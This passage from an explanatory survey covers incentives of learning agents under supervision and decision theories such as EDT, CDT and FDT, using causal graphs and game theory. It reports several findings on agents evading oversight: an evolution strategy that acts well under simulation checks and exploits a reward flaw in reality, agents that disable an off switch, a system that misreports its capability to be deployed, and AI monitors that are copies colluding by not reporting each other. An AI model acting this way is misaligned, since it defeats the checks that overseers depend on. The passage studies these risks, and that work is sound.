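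Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values that would be correct if nobody ever modified an action, so the modifications don't affect the values that either algorithm ends up with. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a supervisor who blocks some actions could prevent this.

Empirical Sarsa converges to values that account for later modifications, if a stable solution exists. But it still chooses its present action as if that action were certain to happen. It therefore has an incentive to steer towards states with less supervision, but not to disguise its policy from the supervisor.

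Sometimes there is no stable solution. Suppose action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. A supervisor changes action 3 to action 2, but only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. If the agent plans to choose action 1, it does better by first choosing action 3, which is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But if it is certain to choose action 3, the supervisor will change its next choice to action 2, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 is better. The agent cannot settle on either action, much like the program that does the opposite of any prediction.

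The last method is an evolution strategy, which tries out variations on a whole policy and moves towards those that earn more reward. It makes no assumption about how individual actions lead to reward. A policy that fully maximises reward in this sense takes every modification into account, including any that depends on the policy itself.

### What the algorithms did in practice

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which a supervisor checks an agent by simulation. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated copy, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor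 aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

Two other grids come from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of its choices. The last column of the table gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the simulation test.

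| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Policy in the simulation test | Average reward in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task, exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, exploits only in reality | 2.7 |

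In the simulation test, each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An honest agent that chose the real task and completed it would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy beat this by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw where the supervisor was not checking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents are preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

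In the grids, the algorithms show the same trade-off as the realistic and ignorant agents. Those that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they do not foresee its effect on their later actions, while those that avoid the whisky disable the switch.

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning in such grids even though, like Sarsa, it is "on-policy" (it learns the value of the policy it is following). This corrects researchers' earlier suspicion that Sarsa and Q-learning behave differently there because Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is not.

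Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing which action the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action actually taken, it ignores the modification. If it records the action the agent chose, it treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to plan for it. Designers could record the actual action when a supervisor intervenes and the chosen action when the agent is drunk. The resulting agent would leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends only on what the policy would do in the present state, so it would fail in the simulation test, where the supervisor looks at what the policy would do in other states.

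The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action, unlike large neural networks. They also do not cover REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the best action and the middle one and averaged −0.54. None of the other algorithms showed this pattern, and Langlois and Everitt left it for later work to explain.

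## Decision rules as variables in diagrams and games

In Langlois and Everitt's simulation test, the supervisor responded to the agent's whole policy, not just its latest action. An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot show this properly because it has a node for each decision but none for the rule that produces it. Giving the rule its own node lets the diagram show what the rule adapts to and who else responds to it.

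### A node for the rule behind each variable

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a mechanised causal graph, in which every variable $V$ has a partner $\tilde V$ called its mechanism. The mechanism determines how $V$ depends on the variables that point to it. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, while any other variable's mechanism is a fact about how the world works.

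Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but because of ice, its final position ($X$) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese ($U$) is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The mouse would do better to go left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually sent it the wrong way.

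The ordinary arrows follow the order of events, $D\to X\to U$. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, $\tilde X\to\tilde D$ and $\tilde U\to\tilde D$, because the mouse's rule adapts to the ice and to where the cheese is placed. The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can learn about it, for instance over many trials. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the rule stays the same.

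### Telling agents from other systems

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The procedure finds the arrows by changing one variable or mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. The experimenter then tests what the agent wants. If the cheese is made independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is placed, so it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility.

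Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in a way the agents notice, and the agents must respond optimally each time. These conditions are easiest to approximate in a software simulation.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

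The extra nodes also show why rewarding a recommendation system for predicted clicks may not remove its incentive to change users' opinions. If the designers fit the predictions to past clicks, an arrow runs from the mechanism behind users' later opinions to the mechanism behind the reward, and another runs from the reward's mechanism to the system's policy. An ordinary diagram leaves out these arrows. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive test of Everitt, Carey and colleagues is reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

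*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in a model with mechanism nodes and none in essentially the same model without them. It also argues that agency is a matter of degree and proposes a continuous measure of it. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they say the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left out the cheese, for example, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility.

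### Choosing an action or choosing a rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same graphs to compare theories of rational choice. Its main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing \$1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

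Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as evidence about the world. An agent that takes one box should expect 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000, and an agent that takes both should expect 0.01 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 = \$11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause. In the graph, CDT sets $D$ by intervention, which cuts the arrow from the rule $\tilde D$ to the action, so the action carries no information about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth \$1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so CDT recommends taking both.

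Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the rule instead of the action. The prediction depends on the rule, so a rule of taking one box usually puts the million there. The three calculations are

$$\text{EDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid D,Obs]\qquad \text{CDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D),Obs]\qquad \text{FDT: }\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$$

where $Obs$ is what the agent has observed and $do$ marks an intervention.

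FDT leaves out $Obs$, which matters if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. An agent that can already see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice, so EDT agrees with CDT and takes both boxes. FDT still takes only the second box because it is updateless, like the agent in Demski's work that pays the coin-tossing stranger. MacDermott and colleagues also define updateless versions of EDT and CDT.

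| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defects |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

Giving the rule its own node also avoids a paradox. An agent could follow the rule "take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there", which would make any prediction of its action false once the predictor acted on it. If the predictor instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, it can be right about every rule, including this one.

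### Beliefs about what others believe

In these problems, the predictor and the agent both understand the situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to cases where the players disagree about which game they are in. Each player has beliefs about the diagram and about the other players' beliefs, including what they believe about its own beliefs.

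In one example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The capability is high with probability 0.1, and both the human and the system can see it. The system scores 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human scores 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. But the system wrongly believes that the human cannot see its capability and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. It also believes that the human understands the test in this same way.

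Game theorists usually assume that such beliefs come from one shared prior, which each player has updated on private information. No shared prior fits this case, because the system is certain of the wrong game whichever game is real. A shared prior would therefore have to give the real game a probability of zero, yet the human is certain of the real game.

Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others', also gives odd results here. The human is sure that the system's imagined game is not real, so any human policy for that game, even random choice, is a best reply. In equilibrium, the system can therefore expect the human to act at random in a game that the system thinks they both understand.

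Foxabbott and colleagues avoid this by ending the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and working up from the deepest level. Suppose the system believes that the human expects honest reports. In the game the system imagines, the human would deploy it only if it reported low capability, so it always does so and expects a score of 1. The real human sees the true capability and deploys the system only if the report is true. The system's average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it would have scored 1 by being honest.

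The answer depends on the belief at the bottom of the chain. If the system thought the human expected meaningless reports, it would predict that the human would always deploy it, since the expected payoff, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, is positive. It would then have no reason to prefer a false report to a true one. The top of the chain matters less here because the human can see whether the report is true and doesn't need to predict it.

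### The absent-minded driver

An agent can face a similar prediction problem when no other agent is involved. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has passed one, so he has to use the same rule at both.

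If he never exits, he gets 1, and if he always exits, he gets 0. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he can expect

$$4p(1-p)+p^2$$

The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. This is the plan he should make before setting out.

When he reaches an exit, he has to consider which one it is. On the best plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so it seems natural to give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders $p$ and assumes that his new choice will also apply at any exit still to come. His expected payoff is

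$$0.6\,[4p(1-p)+p^2]+0.4\,[4(1-p)+p]$$

This is 1.6 at $p=2/3$ but 1.8 at $p=1/3$, so he wants to exit more often than he had planned. But if he used $p=1/3$ at both exits, his expected payoff would be only 1. The calculation overvalues $p=1/3$ because its second part still uses the old plan's probability of 2/3 for getting past the first exit.

Suppose instead that he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at 2/3. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and if he is at the second, it is worth 1. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Exiting is also worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

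Aumann, Hart and Perry defend this second calculation in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa proposes rewriting the problem with a separate agent at each exit, so that no agent faces two decisions on the same route that he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that it is just as mysterious for the driver to assume that a change of mind at one exit tells him nothing about what he will do at an identical exit further on. They also point out that Gilboa's two-agent game has an additional equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which a single forgetful driver cannot achieve.

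Their reply also turns the puzzle into a case of self-modification. Suppose a program calculates the driver's rule at each exit, then lets him either carry out the result or erase the program and install one that continues with some other fixed probability. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, a driver who thinks he kept the program at any earlier exit expects 1.8 from erasing it and 1.6 from keeping it. The only recommendation he would never want to erase is 4/9, but following it throughout gives him an expected payoff of about 1.19, which is less than he would get from the best plan.

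In a mechanised graph, the driver has one decision rule with arrows to two decisions. If he chooses the rule without updating on having reached an exit, as an updateless agent would, he keeps to his plan of continuing with probability 2/3 and gets an expected payoff of 4/3.

### Programs that read each other

The driver's two decisions come from the same rule, so they always match. Separate agents can get a similar benefit if each can read the other's rule. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so ordinary game theory recommends it to both.

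In some games, each player submits a program that receives the other program's text before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the idea. Meulemans and colleagues cite his work, along with Barasz and colleagues (2014) and Critch (2019), as examples of research on agents with access to each other's code.

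One program that works is "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. But two programmers who both wanted to cooperate would fail if one of them added a blank line to the program.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two such programs would wait for each other forever, each needing a proof about the other first. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let $A$ and $B$ be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate, and let $\Box$ mean "is provable". The programs' code guarantees that

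$$A\leftrightarrow\Box B\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\leftrightarrow\Box A$$

Suppose that "$A$ and $B$" is provable. Then $B$ is provable, so the first program cooperates, and $A$ is provable, so the second does too. We can formalize this argument in the theory, so the theory proves that if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find the proof and cooperate, without either having to trust the other first. This is the same theorem that stopped an agent from approving its successor.

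The programs need not have the same text. If their theory proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit them, because the theory cannot prove that a defector cooperates. A player who submits a different program therefore gets at most 3 if that program cooperates and at most 1 if it defects. A real program also has to limit its search, so it cooperates only if the proof is short enough to find.

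The result reverses if each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If $A$ and $B$ now stand for the two programs defecting, the same two equivalences hold, so Löb's theorem implies that both programs defect, even though the new rule sounds more generous.

### When it pays to be rewritten

An agent with readable code may have a good reason to change it. Suppose an agent that always defects is about to play against a program that cooperates only with provable cooperators. The agent will get a payoff of 1 if it stays the same, but 3 if it first rewrites itself into a copy of its opponent. It could do this by changing only its decision rule and keeping its utility function, so it does not have to value cooperation for its own sake.

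This does not contradict Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, which assumes modification-independence. Here the opponent's move depends directly on the rewrite.

The agent with transparent boxes is in the same position. If it chooses by EDT or CDT, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will usually foresee this and leave the second one empty. MacDermott and colleagues put its expected winnings at about \$11,000. If it could first bind itself to take only the second box whenever that box is full, it could expect

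$$0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times\$1{,}000=\$990{,}010$$

The last term covers the cases where the predictor is wrong and the agent takes the \$1,000. Both kinds of agent would therefore accept the binding commitment if offered it beforehand. An updateless agent gets the same result without rewriting itself.

An agent that follows CDT gains from rewriting its code only if it does so before the predictor reads it, because a later rewrite cannot change the prediction. Once the predictor has read the code, the agent would undo the rewrite if it could, so the predictor has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run.

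Sometimes the reader wants to change the agent's tastes and not just its decisions. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother who can tell when her child is lying offers to pay for lunch if the child becomes a vegetarian by coming to find meat repulsive. The child compares the total utility of the two futures and decides to pay for lunch instead. The same comparison would favour accepting if the reward were large enough or the change short enough. The comparison becomes harder if the child values having certain desires, as someone might refuse to start wanting to kill people even if they were guaranteed never to do it. It is harder still if the change affects how the child will judge later offers.

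Kenton and colleagues' graphs show how such offers escape the usual incentive test. In one of their examples, no ordinary path leads from an agent's decision $A$ to its own utility $U^A$, but its rule can still affect that utility through another agent's rule:

$$\tilde A\to\tilde B\to B\to U^A$$

If the second agent reads the first agent's code before choosing its own rule, the first agent has a reason to influence that code. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not do this, so their procedure mislabels the example. They leave open which agents would learn to do it.

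### Playing against a copy

An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself does not need to read the other player's code. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents choose at the same time, and neither can affect the other's choice. Suppose an agent thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability $r$. Under EDT, the expected value of cooperating is $3r$ and that of defecting is $r+5(1-r)$, so the agent cooperates whenever $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For perfect copies, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. A CDT agent treats its twin's choice as fixed and defects, since defecting adds 2 if the twin cooperates and 1 if it defects.

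FDT also cooperates, but only because it uses an unusual notion of cause. An ordinary intervention on one agent's rule would change the result of compiling the source code in that agent's machine and leave the twin unchanged. FDT's intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so it changes both agents. Updateless CDT uses the ordinary intervention, so it defects here even though it takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

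Meulemans and colleagues build this kind of reasoning into a theory of games. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about a universe that includes the agent, so its choice can count as evidence about what others will do. An embedded equilibrium uses the true similarities between the agents instead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents end up playing close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs include a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues had used similar tools to reach ordinary Nash equilibria, but their players assume that everyone chooses strategies independently.

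The result does not rule out mistaken cooperation. An agent's predictions become accurate about what actually happens, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two unrelated agents could therefore keep cooperating because each wrongly believes that the other would defect if it did. An agent that experimented with defecting might learn otherwise.

Whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence remains disputed. Defenders of CDT argue that the agent cannot affect the twin's choice, so defecting brings more whatever the twin does. Critics usually answer that agents who reason this way predictably end up with 1 each, while agents who follow rival theories get 3. CDT's defenders can reply that those agents were lucky to be paired with cooperators.

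Cases in which the evidence has nothing to do with similarity are more troubling for EDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses one such case, a blackmail problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a scandal will cost an agent \$1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether the scandal is coming, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter demanding \$1,000 if either the scandal is coming or the agent will pay, but not both. When the letter arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so EDT pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an agent that follows this rule expects to lose 0.01 × \$1,000,000 + 0.99 × \$1,000 = \$10,990, while one that refuses expects to lose \$10,000.

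An updateless version of EDT refuses, because it compares the two rules before any letter arrives. It also cooperates with its twin. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It also has a practical advantage, because an agent could in principle estimate the probabilities it needs by watching what happens to similar agents. FDT requires an agent to know what would follow if its code compiled differently everywhere, and nobody yet knows how it could discover that, even in principle.

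MacDermott and colleagues also see a danger in cooperation between similar agents. Some safety proposals have several AI systems monitor one another and rely on each having a reason to report the others. If the systems are copies that treat their own choices as evidence of what the others will choose, they may all decline to report one another, even without communicating.
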